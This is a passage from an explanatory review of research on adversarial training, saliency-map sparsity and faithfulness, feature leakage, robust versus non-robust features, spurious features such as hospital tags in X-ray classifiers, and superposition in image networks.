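The gain in sparsity was tiny on Imagenette, where the attack budget in training was only 1/255, compared with 0.1 on the other two datasets. Lunk and colleagues found that sparsity rises with the budget, so the small budget is the most likely reason. The small budget doesn't explain why clean accuracy fell by more than 25 percentage points, while accuracy under attack rose only from 1.6% to 12.2%. Gong and colleagues lost no accuracy on the same photographs with a budget of 0.01, so the way this network was trained probably caused much of the loss. The averages for sparsity and stability leave out every image that any of the compared networks got wrong.

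To make the maps steadier, Bhusal and colleagues added a block near the start of the network that blurs its internal signals slightly and adds the result to the originals. Combined with adversarial training, the block improved the relative output stability of the gradients from 13.12 to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST and from 2.88 to 2.77 on Imagenette, and left the Gini index within 0.01 of its previous value. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was negligible (2.55 to 2.54). The type of blur also matters, since two alternative filters made the integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST less stable than they were with adversarial training alone.

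### Removing the highlighted pixels

Bhusal and colleagues tested faithfulness with ROAD, a method that removes the highest-ranked pixels step by step and fills the gaps with noisy estimates based on the neighbouring pixels. If the gaps were left black, the network may fail simply because it wasn't trained on images like that. A larger average drop in performance means a more faithful map.

| Dataset | Gradients, standard → adversarial | Integrated gradients, standard → adversarial |
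| --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| Imagenette | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

Adversarial training raised three of the six faithfulness scores, lowered two slightly and left one unchanged. These changes didn't match the gains in sparsity. On Fashion-MNIST, the Gini index of the gradients rose most, but faithfulness fell slightly. On Imagenette, integrated gradients became clearly more faithful with hardly any gain in sparsity. The scores also compare different networks, and some networks lose accuracy faster than others whichever pixels are removed.

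Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, designed a test called DiffROAR that avoids this last problem. They rank the pixels of every image by the size of the network's gradient and make two datasets. One keeps only the top-ranked pixels of each image, say the top 10%, and the other keeps the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. They train a new network on each dataset and subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means that the top-ranked pixels contain more information about the label than the bottom-ranked ones. A random ranking gives a difference of zero on average.

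Standard networks did badly. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten classes, the difference was negative when the datasets kept less than about 40% of the pixels, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest. On Fashion-MNIST, ranking pixels by a standard network's gradients was no better than ranking them at random. The standard network got a positive difference throughout only on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

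Adversarially trained networks had positive differences on all four datasets, and larger attack budgets gave larger differences. Shah and colleagues also tested three other network designs on CIFAR-10, keeping 20% of the pixels. With standard training, the differences were about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points. With l-infinity training at ε = 6/255, all three were about 15 points.

Networks trained against l2 attacks also did much better than standard ones. Lunk and colleagues had found that l2 training hardly changes how sparse the gradients are on CIFAR-10, so sparsity probably doesn't explain the improvement, at least on those images. Robust training may make gradients both sparser and more faithful without one causing the other.

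DiffROAR assumes that the new networks learn to use the same features as the original, a weakness that Shah and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't rank redundant features. If every feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, any single pixel is enough to identify the label, so even a perfectly faithful map gets a difference of zero.

### Digits next to empty blocks

Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST so that they would know which pixels matter. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a meaningless pattern, a square with lines through it, that is the same in every image. Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the meaningless block changed almost none of their answers.

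The standard networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while the gradients of networks trained against l2 attacks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the standard networks' error "feature leakage" because the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. When they fixed the digit at the top of every image, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only the digit too.

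Shah and colleagues reproduced the effect with ten numbers in place of an image. One of the first five numbers equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. A linear classifier can add up the first five numbers and always be right, but its gradient is 1 for all five, wherever the label is. A neural network's gradient could highlight only the place with the label, but they prove that for a very wide network with one hidden layer, a solution of the kind that standard training tends toward has equally large gradients in all five places. The networks they trained behaved this way too. After l-infinity training with a budget of 0.35, the gradient highlighted only the place with the label.

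An attack can make it useful for the network to ignore the empty places. If the score is the sum of the first five numbers, the attacker can move each of them by 0.35 and reduce the margin from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75. Suppose the network instead soft-thresholds each number by 0.35 before adding them. The attacker can reduce the number with the label from 1 to 0.65, which leaves 0.30 after thresholding. The other four can reach only −0.35, which becomes zero. The margin is still 0.30, so the answer is correct. On the original input, this score has a gradient of 1 at the label and zero everywhere else. In this example, the explanation becomes both sparser and more faithful.

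Leakage may not be an error, though. Adding a stroke to the meaningless block could make it resemble a digit and change the standard network's score, and the gradient correctly shows this sensitivity. Shah and colleagues grant that the effect seems natural in hindsight. They object that people use saliency maps to find which part of a particular image led to the answer, and would wrongly conclude that the meaningless block did.

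### Leakage in integrated gradients

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, repeated the BlockMNIST experiment with integrated gradients and found leakage even after adversarial training. They measured leakage as the average l2 norm of the attributions in the meaningless block, which would ideally be zero.

| Training | Leakage | Accuracy under l-infinity attack | Clean accuracy |
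| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 3.66 | 0% | 99.1% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 3.32 | 0% | 99.0% |
| Adversarial, projected gradient descent | 2.31 | 28% | 99.0% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 3.46 | 21% | 94.6% |
| Yang and colleagues' penalty | 2.26 | 29% | 93.1% |

Adversarial training with the stronger attack reduced leakage by about 37%. A direct penalty on the input gradient made the network moderately robust but barely reduced leakage, and Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness alone isn't enough to prevent it. They argue that this penalty covers only one class's score at a time, so the network can still respond to patterns that matter for another class. Their own penalty, which covers all the classes together, reduced leakage about as much as adversarial training did but lowered clean accuracy by six percentage points.

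The plain gradient can be clean while integrated gradients leak, because integrated gradients also depend on darker versions of the image, and adversarial training offers no protection so far from the training images. Let a be the brightness of the digit and b that of the meaningless block, both from 0 to 1, and take the score

a + b × max(0, 1 − 2a)

At a = b = 1 the gradient is (1, 0), and blanking out the meaningless block would leave the score at 1. But the block affects the score in images where the digit is dim. Integrated gradients therefore attribute 0.75 to the digit and 0.25 to the block.

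This can't be the whole explanation, because Shah and colleagues also tried integrated gradients on their robust networks and report no leakage. They judged it from pictures, in which faint attributions are easy to miss. The l2 norm that Yang and colleagues use includes even faint attributions and doesn't depend on how strongly the map highlights the digit. It also grows with the overall scale of the network's scores. A map with nearly all its brightest pixels on the digit could therefore still have a leakage of 2.31. The networks also differ. Those of Yang and colleagues still misclassified at least 72% of the images under their l-infinity attack, and the one trained on one-step attacks misclassified all of them. Adversarial training therefore seems to reduce leakage by an amount that depends on the training and the measure, and it may not remove all of it.

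### Ratings by graduate students

Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate saliency maps of images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each student saw 20 images with three maps each, in random order, without knowing which network had produced which map. The students rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and that they trusted the classification because of it.

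| Training | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as easiest to understand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students clearly preferred the adversarially trained network's maps to the standard ones, which they often called "too noisy". But on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that the adversarially trained network's maps were sufficient (2.99, the middle of the scale). Many described these maps as "sharper but incomplete", and some wrote that they missed structure around the object.

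The students liked the smoothed maps best, but sparsity doesn't explain why. The smoothed network's gradients were slightly less sparse than those of the network with adversarial training alone, with a Gini index 0.01 lower on both datasets. The students seem to have wanted maps that showed the whole object with little noise, and a map can be too sparse to show the whole object.

The study measured the students' opinions but didn't test whether they could predict the network's answer to a new image or find one of its mistakes. A map that neatly outlines the object may also seem convincing because it matches what people would look at, whether or not the network relied on those pixels.

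### Models with two or eight features

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) directly tested people's understanding of linear models in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear regression. The model had either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could see the model's weights, and others only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and for ordinary apartments both models made the same predictions after rounding.

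The researchers first asked participants to guess what the model would predict. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model made the smallest errors. People who saw all eight weights made larger errors than anyone else, including people who saw no weights. Seeing a short list of weights therefore helped people follow the calculation, but seeing a longer list seems to have overwhelmed them.

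This understanding didn't lead to better decisions. The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, so they would have done better to follow it. But those with the visible two-feature model followed it no more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature model.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models valued a bathroom at $350,000 and overestimated the apartment's price. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't, and the same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices. In a later experiment, they added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference almost disappeared. The researchers suggest that people who were busy studying the weights failed to notice the odd combination of rooms.

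These experiments are good evidence for the narrow claim that people can predict the output of a sparse linear model more easily. The comparison also favoured sparsity in one respect, because the two-feature model was almost as accurate as the eight-feature one. A robust classifier often loses more accuracy when it drops features.

### Explanations for fraud analysts

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) found no advantage for sparse explanations of individual decisions. They had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases with a model's prediction and, in most conditions, an explanation of it. The 3,735 reviews covered real financial transactions and cases from public datasets on topics such as credit and health risks.

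The explanations were Shapley values, which measure how much the output changes on average when the model receives a feature's true value. The features it hasn't yet received need substitute values, and the researchers compared eight ways of choosing them, four of which are in the table. An odds ratio above 1 for clarity means that reviewers called the explanation clear more often than average, and one above 1 for confidence means that they felt surer of their decision than they did without an explanation.

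| Replacement for a missing feature | Average sparsity rank (1 = sparsest of 8) | Odds ratio, clarity | Odds ratio, confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From cases with a chosen range of outputs | 2.15 | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| Zero | 3.97 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data | 4.98 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| From similar cases | 5.68 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

Reviewers often found the two sparsest versions confusing. The least sparse of the eight, which draws on similar cases, raised their confidence the most. Sparser explanations were again associated with lower confidence when Oliveira e Silva and colleagues analysed individual cases and controlled for difficulty and experience.

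None of the eight versions reliably made the decisions more accurate, so the extra confidence was unjustified. A sparse explanation that leaves people less confident may even be safer. The sparsest version was also the most sensitive to small changes in the input, which may be why people found it confusing. None of the models were adversarially trained, and the paper notes that results may differ for images.

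### How correct an explanation has to be

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more faithful explanations help people predict a model's answers. The researchers showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve had a highlighted stretch that supposedly determined the AI's answer. The researchers had designed the AI's rule, so they could control exactly how correct the highlighting was. For each participant, it overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice curves with feedback, the participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

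People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So a small improvement in a faithfulness score may make no difference to users. Even with perfectly correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

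Results for saliency maps of photographs are no more encouraging. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Colin and colleagues in which people learned from saliency maps and then predicted a network's answers to new images. The study found no clear link between how faithful the maps were and how well people predicted, and on some images more faithful maps went with worse predictions. But the maps also differed in sparsity and complexity, so the study couldn't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

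Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations and their own understanding. These ratings were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the highlighting was fully correct. Nobody knows how correct the maps in the study of graduate students were, so the higher ratings for the adversarially trained networks may not mean the students understood those networks better.

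## Whether the surviving features are meaningful to people

An explanation that is faithful and easy to read can still point to features that mean nothing to people, or that people recognise but would reject as reasons for the label. The argument's last premise is that adversarial training prevents this. The reasoning is that an attack can fool a network without visibly changing the image, so the network must depend on something people don't see, and training against attacks should make it depend on what they do see.

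### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this idea precise. They call any function that turns an input into a number a feature. A single pixel is one example, and a measure of how furry an animal looks is another. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1:

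- a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive;
- it is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker changes every input to make y·f(x) as low as possible;
- it is useful but non-robust if the attacker can make the average negative.

For a single coordinate with strength a and standard deviation σ, the average is a/σ before an l-infinity attack with budget ε and (a − ε)/σ after. The coordinate is robust when its strength exceeds ε, which is also when a robust linear classifier uses an independent feature. With a budget of 0.25, the earlier measurement that is always 0.2 or −0.2 is non-robust, even though it has the highest possible usefulness, 1. The noisy measurement with a strength of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 3 has a usefulness of only 0.1 but is robust.

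These definitions don't mention people. Whether robust features are also human-meaningful is a separate question, which needs evidence.

### Two rebuilt datasets

Ilyas and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of feature in real images by rebuilding the training data. To make a dataset of robust features, they started with an adversarially trained network. For each training image, say of a frog, they picked a second image regardless of its label, changed its pixels until the network's last layer before the output responded as it did to the frog, and labelled the result "frog". Patterns that the robust network doesn't use should stay as they were in the second image, so they shouldn't help to predict the label.

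A new network given only standard training on these images did well on the original test images, both clean and attacked. When the researchers built the dataset with a standard network instead, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) quote scores from this experiment of 0.854 for the robust CIFAR-10 dataset and 0.823 for the non-robust one. Images from the robust network resembled the frog, while those from the standard network looked more like the image the researchers had started from.

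The other experiment used images that look mislabelled to people. Ilyas and colleagues took a picture of, say, a dog, changed it very slightly so that a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on such images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. In one version they chose the wrong labels at random, and in another they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat".

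| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the stricter test. A network that learned only what people can see in those images would label every real dog a cat and get almost every test image wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come mostly from the tiny changes, which contain patterns that also occur in real cats. With random labels, a little of the accuracy may come from robust features, because the attack also alters them slightly, according to a finding by Gabriel Goh that Ilyas and colleagues cite.

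Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a standard network can be both faithful and meaningful to people, because the network uses patterns that people can't interpret. A method that cleans up a saliency map after training would hide some of these patterns. This is a good argument for changing the training instead of the map, but it doesn't show that people can interpret every feature that survives robust training.

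### Gradients that look like objects

The most striking evidence for the premise is visual. Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the input gradients of robust networks highlight things people consider relevant, while those of standard networks mostly look like noise. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) reviews the work that followed. Other researchers found that they could create rough images of a class by repeatedly changing an input along a robust network's gradient. Such gradients, now called perceptually aligned, also appear in networks that average their outputs over random noise. Conversely, training a network to have aligned gradients can make it more robust.

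Ilyas and colleagues offer an explanation for normally distributed features and l2 attacks. They show that robust training can turn a linear classifier's gradient towards the difference between the two class averages. In images, that difference often looks like something recognizable. Suppose two independent features both have a strength of 1, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The best standard weights divide each feature's strength by its variance, giving (1, 100), so the classifier depends almost entirely on the second feature. Under an l2 attack, Kumano's formula adds a constant to both variances. With a constant of 1, the weights are (0.50, 0.99), much closer to the direction of the class difference, (1, 1).

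An l-infinity attack doesn't have this effect here. With a budget of 0.25, it reduces both strengths to 0.75, and dividing by the variances gives (0.75, 75), which points in the same direction as (1, 100). The l1 penalty can remove weak features, but it doesn't stop a classifier from favouring features with little variation. This explanation of aligned gradients therefore doesn't automatically extend to the attack that makes weights sparse.

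Srinivas and colleagues have a more general explanation. Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements, and they are often pictured as a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. Moving along the surface gives another plausible image, while moving off it gives something like static. They prove that for very small random noise, a network is insensitive to changes off the surface exactly when its gradient lies nearly along the surface.

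With two features, the surface can be the horizontal axis, so x₂ is always zero in real data. A model with gradient (3, 1) then has 1/10 of its squared gradient off the surface, because 1² is a tenth of 3² + 1². Random noise in x₂ alone therefore causes 1/10 of the average squared change in output that noise in both features causes. A robust model can reduce the second weight to zero without losing accuracy, but reducing the first would make it worse at its task. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that robust training removes off-surface sensitivity first for this reason, though they haven't proved this for neural networks.

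Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity to off-surface noise fell while sensitivity to on-surface noise stayed about the same, and the gradients became more aligned. With still stronger training, the networks also became insensitive to realistic changes, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less aligned. The same decline appeared on small ImageNet images, so a larger attack budget doesn't always make gradients more meaningful.

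Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradients with the output of a diffusion model, which generates images. Instead of asking people to judge the similarity, they used an automatic measure that usually agrees with human judgement. They used l2 attacks for the adversarial training in their own experiments.

### A hospital tag and a faint lesion

Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier is zero on the distractor. But their signal includes everything that predicts the label, even features that are not part of what the label means. In their example of cats and dogs, the background is a distractor only because they assume both animals appear equally often in every setting.

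Medical images often violate this assumption. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) mentions models for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 that relied on hospital-specific markers and did poorly elsewhere. Such a marker is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data, perhaps because one hospital treats more serious cases, but isn't a sign of disease.

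Suppose a classifier of chest X-rays has two features, a hospital tag and a lesion signal. The tag is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time, so its mean is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for ill patients and −0.8 for healthy ones. The lesion signal has a mean of 0.2 for ill patients and −0.2 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its sign alone gives the right diagnosis 97.7% of the time. The two features are independent given the label, and both labels are equally common.

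If the attack budget is 0.25, the lesion's strength of 0.2 is below the threshold and the tag's 0.8 is above it, so adversarial training gives the lesion zero weight and keeps the tag. The table includes a second hospital, where the tag has no relation to the disease.

| Classifier | First hospital, clean | First hospital, attacked | Second hospital, clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 98.8% | 43.0% | 96.1% |
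| Adversarially trained (tag only) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Lesion only | 97.7% | 30.9% | 97.7% |

The robust classifier is sparse, stable and easy to explain, and its explanation is perfectly faithful, but it is useless at the second hospital. No budget makes the classifier use the lesion without the tag. Below 0.2 it uses both features, between 0.2 and 0.8 it uses only the tag, and from 0.8 upwards it uses neither. This is because a feature's threshold depends on how large the feature is and how closely it follows the label, not on a doctor's reason for preferring the lesion.

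A sparse explanation would at least reveal the problem, provided the doctor can recognise the tag. A doctor who saw that the model used only the tag would reject the model, but could more easily overlook the standard model's small reliance on it.

### Spurious features in regressions and photographs

Moayeri and colleagues studied a regression in which the outcome depends only on some "core" features, while other, spurious features are correlated with the core ones. Standard training with enough data gives the spurious features zero weight. They found that training against l1 or l2 attacks gives the spurious features weight, which increases with the attack budget. Training against l-infinity attacks gives them weight only when they have a larger scale than the core features.

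The difference arises because the damage from an attack depends on the dual norm of the weights. Suppose the outcome equals a core feature x₁, and x₂ is a spurious, almost perfect copy of it. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then make nearly the same predictions. Splitting the weight reduces the largest weight from 1 to 0.5 and the l2 norm from 1 to 0.71, so it halves the damage from an l1 attack and reduces the damage from an l2 attack by 29%. The l1 norm is 1 in both cases, so an l-infinity attack does the same damage and using the slightly worse copy has no benefit.

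But if the copy is three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on it is enough to make the same prediction. The damage from an l-infinity attack then falls from ε to ε/3, and for a large enough budget this reduction outweighs the copy's small errors. Moayeri and colleagues then changed the relation between core and spurious features in the test data. This change consistently hurt the performance of adversarially trained models with access to all the features more than that of models restricted to the core features. For the l-infinity attack, the test used spurious features three times their original size.

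They also tested twenty public networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten against l2 attacks and ten against l-infinity attacks. One test, ImageNet-9, pastes objects onto new backgrounds and measures how much accuracy falls when the backgrounds come from random classes instead of the object's own. Another, Waterbirds, uses training photographs where 95% of the birds appear in front of their usual habitat, land or water. It compares accuracy on birds in their usual habitat with accuracy on birds in the wrong one. The table counts the robust networks that had a larger accuracy gap than a standard network of the same design.

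| Test | Trained against l2 attacks | Trained against l-infinity attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The l2 result is clear, but the l-infinity result is close to an even split. It doesn't support a general claim that l-infinity training makes networks rely more on backgrounds, or the opposite claim that it removes spurious features. In both tests the gaps tended to grow with the attack budget, even though robust networks have less accuracy to lose. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, classifies 75.8% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 54.5% for the one trained with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

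Other tests gave similar results. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, robust networks did worse than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest. They showed no extra loss on images with noise or blur, which affect objects and backgrounds alike. When Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or the background, l2 training made networks relatively more sensitive to the background on two datasets, but l-infinity training did so on only one of them. They suggest that backgrounds differ less among the 1,000 classes of the other dataset, so the spurious features there may be too small to survive. This explanation fits their theory, but they proposed it after seeing the results. In some cases, l-infinity training even seemed to reduce the reliance on backgrounds, which their theory doesn't explain.

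In a final experiment, they added a spurious feature by giving most CIFAR-10 images from five classes a reddish tint and most from the other five a greenish one, then used standard training. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more attacked images the network classified correctly, as long as the test images had the same tints. A feature can thus be robust and easy to see but irrelevant to what the label means.

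### Attacks that use no predictive feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, shows that networks can be fragile for reasons other than relying on patterns people can't see, which contradicts another assumption of the premise. An ordinary attack that makes a network mistake a dog for a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes often appear against the sky, and other networks can learn from that change. Nakkiran designed an attack that avoids such changes. It fools one network but keeps ten others, trained separately on the same task, answering correctly.

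Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with l-infinity attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, giving each altered image the label of the next class.

| Attack | Fools the original network | Also fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on true labels after training on the altered images | Accuracy on shifted labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

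The new attack works almost as well on the original network, but another network trained on the altered images learns nothing about the true classes from the changes. It learns only what people would see in the images, which is dogs with the wrong label. The changes exploit quirks of one network rather than patterns in the data.

In a second example, every image is all white or all black apart from slight noise in the pixels, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can tell white from black even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1. A neural network trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after a single pass over the data. But after it had memorised the wrong labels, a shift of only 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. Fitting the errors made it fragile, even though the only feature that predicts the label, brightness, is one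 everybody understands.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They added that Nakkiran's examples fail to fool other networks, as they would expect from their account, because networks share useful patterns but not quirks. Both sides therefore accept that fragility has two sources: useful features and the quirks of individual networks. This weakens the inference that a robust network's features are meaningful to people, because robust training might fix a network's quirks without changing which features it uses.

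Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct another function that agrees with it on every real image but changes sharply between them. That function is useful and non-robust under the definition, so every dataset has non-robust features, and we learn nothing about a dataset from knowing that it has them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers more than they intend, and rely on their experiments for the stronger claim.

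### Usefulness beyond classification

Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They used Ilyas and colleagues' method to rebuild CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and trained networks on each version in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, the network had to match two altered copies of the same image, fill in missing patches, or remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the original images.

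| Dataset | Lowest of the four ratios, robust features | Lowest of the four ratios, non-robust features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.074 |

The non-robust version of Tiny-ImageNet still reached a ratio of 0.645 when the network was trained with labels, but only 0.074 when the network had to match altered copies. (The paper gives 0.134 as the lowest ratio for this version, which must be a mistake.) Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. This supports the intuition behind the premise, since people use the same visual features for many purposes. But a feature can be useful for many tasks without being a good reason for a label. For example, a hospital tag on an X-ray would help a network match copies of that X-ray, and a network trained to fill in missing patches would have to learn to draw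 the tag.

They also trained networks on the "robust" dataset and tested them with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than the original researchers had used. Under an l-infinity attack of 4/255, a network with standard training classified only 12.4% of the images correctly, and one trained by matching altered copies of images got 0.2%. Learning the features that a robust network uses therefore doesn't make another network as robust, so calling those features robust is misleading. Some of the robustness must depend on how the network computes and combines them.

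### Images that only a network finds equivalent

An attack changes a network's answer by altering the image in a way that people barely notice. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the reverse, changes that people notice but that have little effect on the network. They recorded how one stage of a network responded to a natural image, then adjusted random noise until that stage responded in almost the same way, and called the result a model metamer. If the network is insensitive only to differences that people also ignore, people should still recognise the object in the metamer.

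In the first experiments, 22 people sorted metamers into 16 categories. For all five standard networks, people recognised fewer of the metamers from later stages, and those from the last stages were often completely unrecognisable, though the networks still put them in the original class. The same happened with networks that recognise spoken words. Some changes to a network's training or design made its metamers easier to recognise, but in every network tested, metamers from late stages remained much harder to recognise than natural images or sounds. Other networks usually failed to recognise them too, which means that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

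Ilyas and colleagues had built their datasets in almost the same way, by matching a late layer's response. Their images resembled the frog only when they used a robust network, which suggests that robust training brings what a network ignores closer to what people ignore. But Feather and colleagues found that how recognisable a network's metamers are doesn't depend only on how well it resists attacks, and that improving one need not improve the other.

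Sparse weights can make this problem worse. The robust X-ray classifier gives the same score to two images with the same tag even if only one shows a lesion, though a radiologist would consider them completely different. Each weight that becomes zero lets another feature change by any amount without affecting the score, and some of those features may be the ones people care about most.

### Learned features

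So far a feature that survives or disappears has mostly been a single coordinate, such as a pixel or a tag. But a pixel rarely means anything by itself, and people explain images in terms of ears, wheels and shadows. A network may represent such a thing as a learned feature, usually a direction in the space of its internal activity. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, and according to the linear representation hypothesis that list is approximately

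a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where each vⱼ is a direction that stands for a concept and aⱼ is how strongly the concept is present. No single unit of the network has to correspond to an ear. A sparse saliency map therefore may not show whether a network uses meaningful learned features, because it only lists pixels.

An l-infinity attack also filters learned features by strength. If a feature is a weighted sum of pixels, v·x, the attacker can move it by up to ε‖v‖₁, so it is robust only if its strength exceeds this amount. For example, a broad shadow on an X-ray might cover 400 pixels and shift each pixel's mean by 0.1, in one direction for ill patients and in the other for healthy ones. If each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, one pixel gives the right diagnosis 54% of the time. The average of all 400 has a standard deviation of 0.05, and its sign is right 97.7% of the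 time. But an attacker with a budget of 0.25 can shift that average by 0.25, which reverses its sign for nearly every patient. The shadow is therefore non-robust by the definition even though it is meaningful to a radiologist, while a small bright tag would count as robust.

### Superposition

Learned features are hard to read partly because a network can have more of them than it has dimensions. This is called superposition. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can fit in three features by placing them 120 degrees apart. It reads the strength of a feature by projecting its activity onto that feature's direction, and for the first one this gives

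a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃

If only one feature is present, its reading is correct and the other two readings are negative, so a ReLU can set them to zero. But an attacker can activate several features at once. If a₁ is 1 and the attacker raises a₂ and a₃ to 0.8, the first feature's reading falls from 1 to 0.2, although a₁ hasn't changed. With many features, small changes are enough. If 100 others each overlap with the first by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 1 to the first feature's reading. Small effects add up in the same way when an l-infinity attack changes hundreds of pixels.

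Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this idea with small networks that represented more classes than they had dimensions. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the attacks pointed in almost the same direction as the theory predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, and the only way to change the network's answer was to change the true class.

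Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of image classifiers and checked whether the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. In a network without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay made the activity occupy fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. A penalty on weights can therefore push more learned features into overlapping directions, even if it makes the weights smaller. The researchers stress that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

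If superposition makes networks fragile, adversarial training might reduce it and make learned features easier to separate. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension in small networks that had to store 100 known features in 20 dimensions. In one pair of networks they compared, different features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

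Nobody knows the true list of features that a real network has learned, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure. They trained sparse autoencoders on 18-layer ResNet-18 networks with different levels of robustness. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of directions. For the same number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that attacks activate additional directions. In the last stage of a network, the average number of active directions rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under a strong attack.

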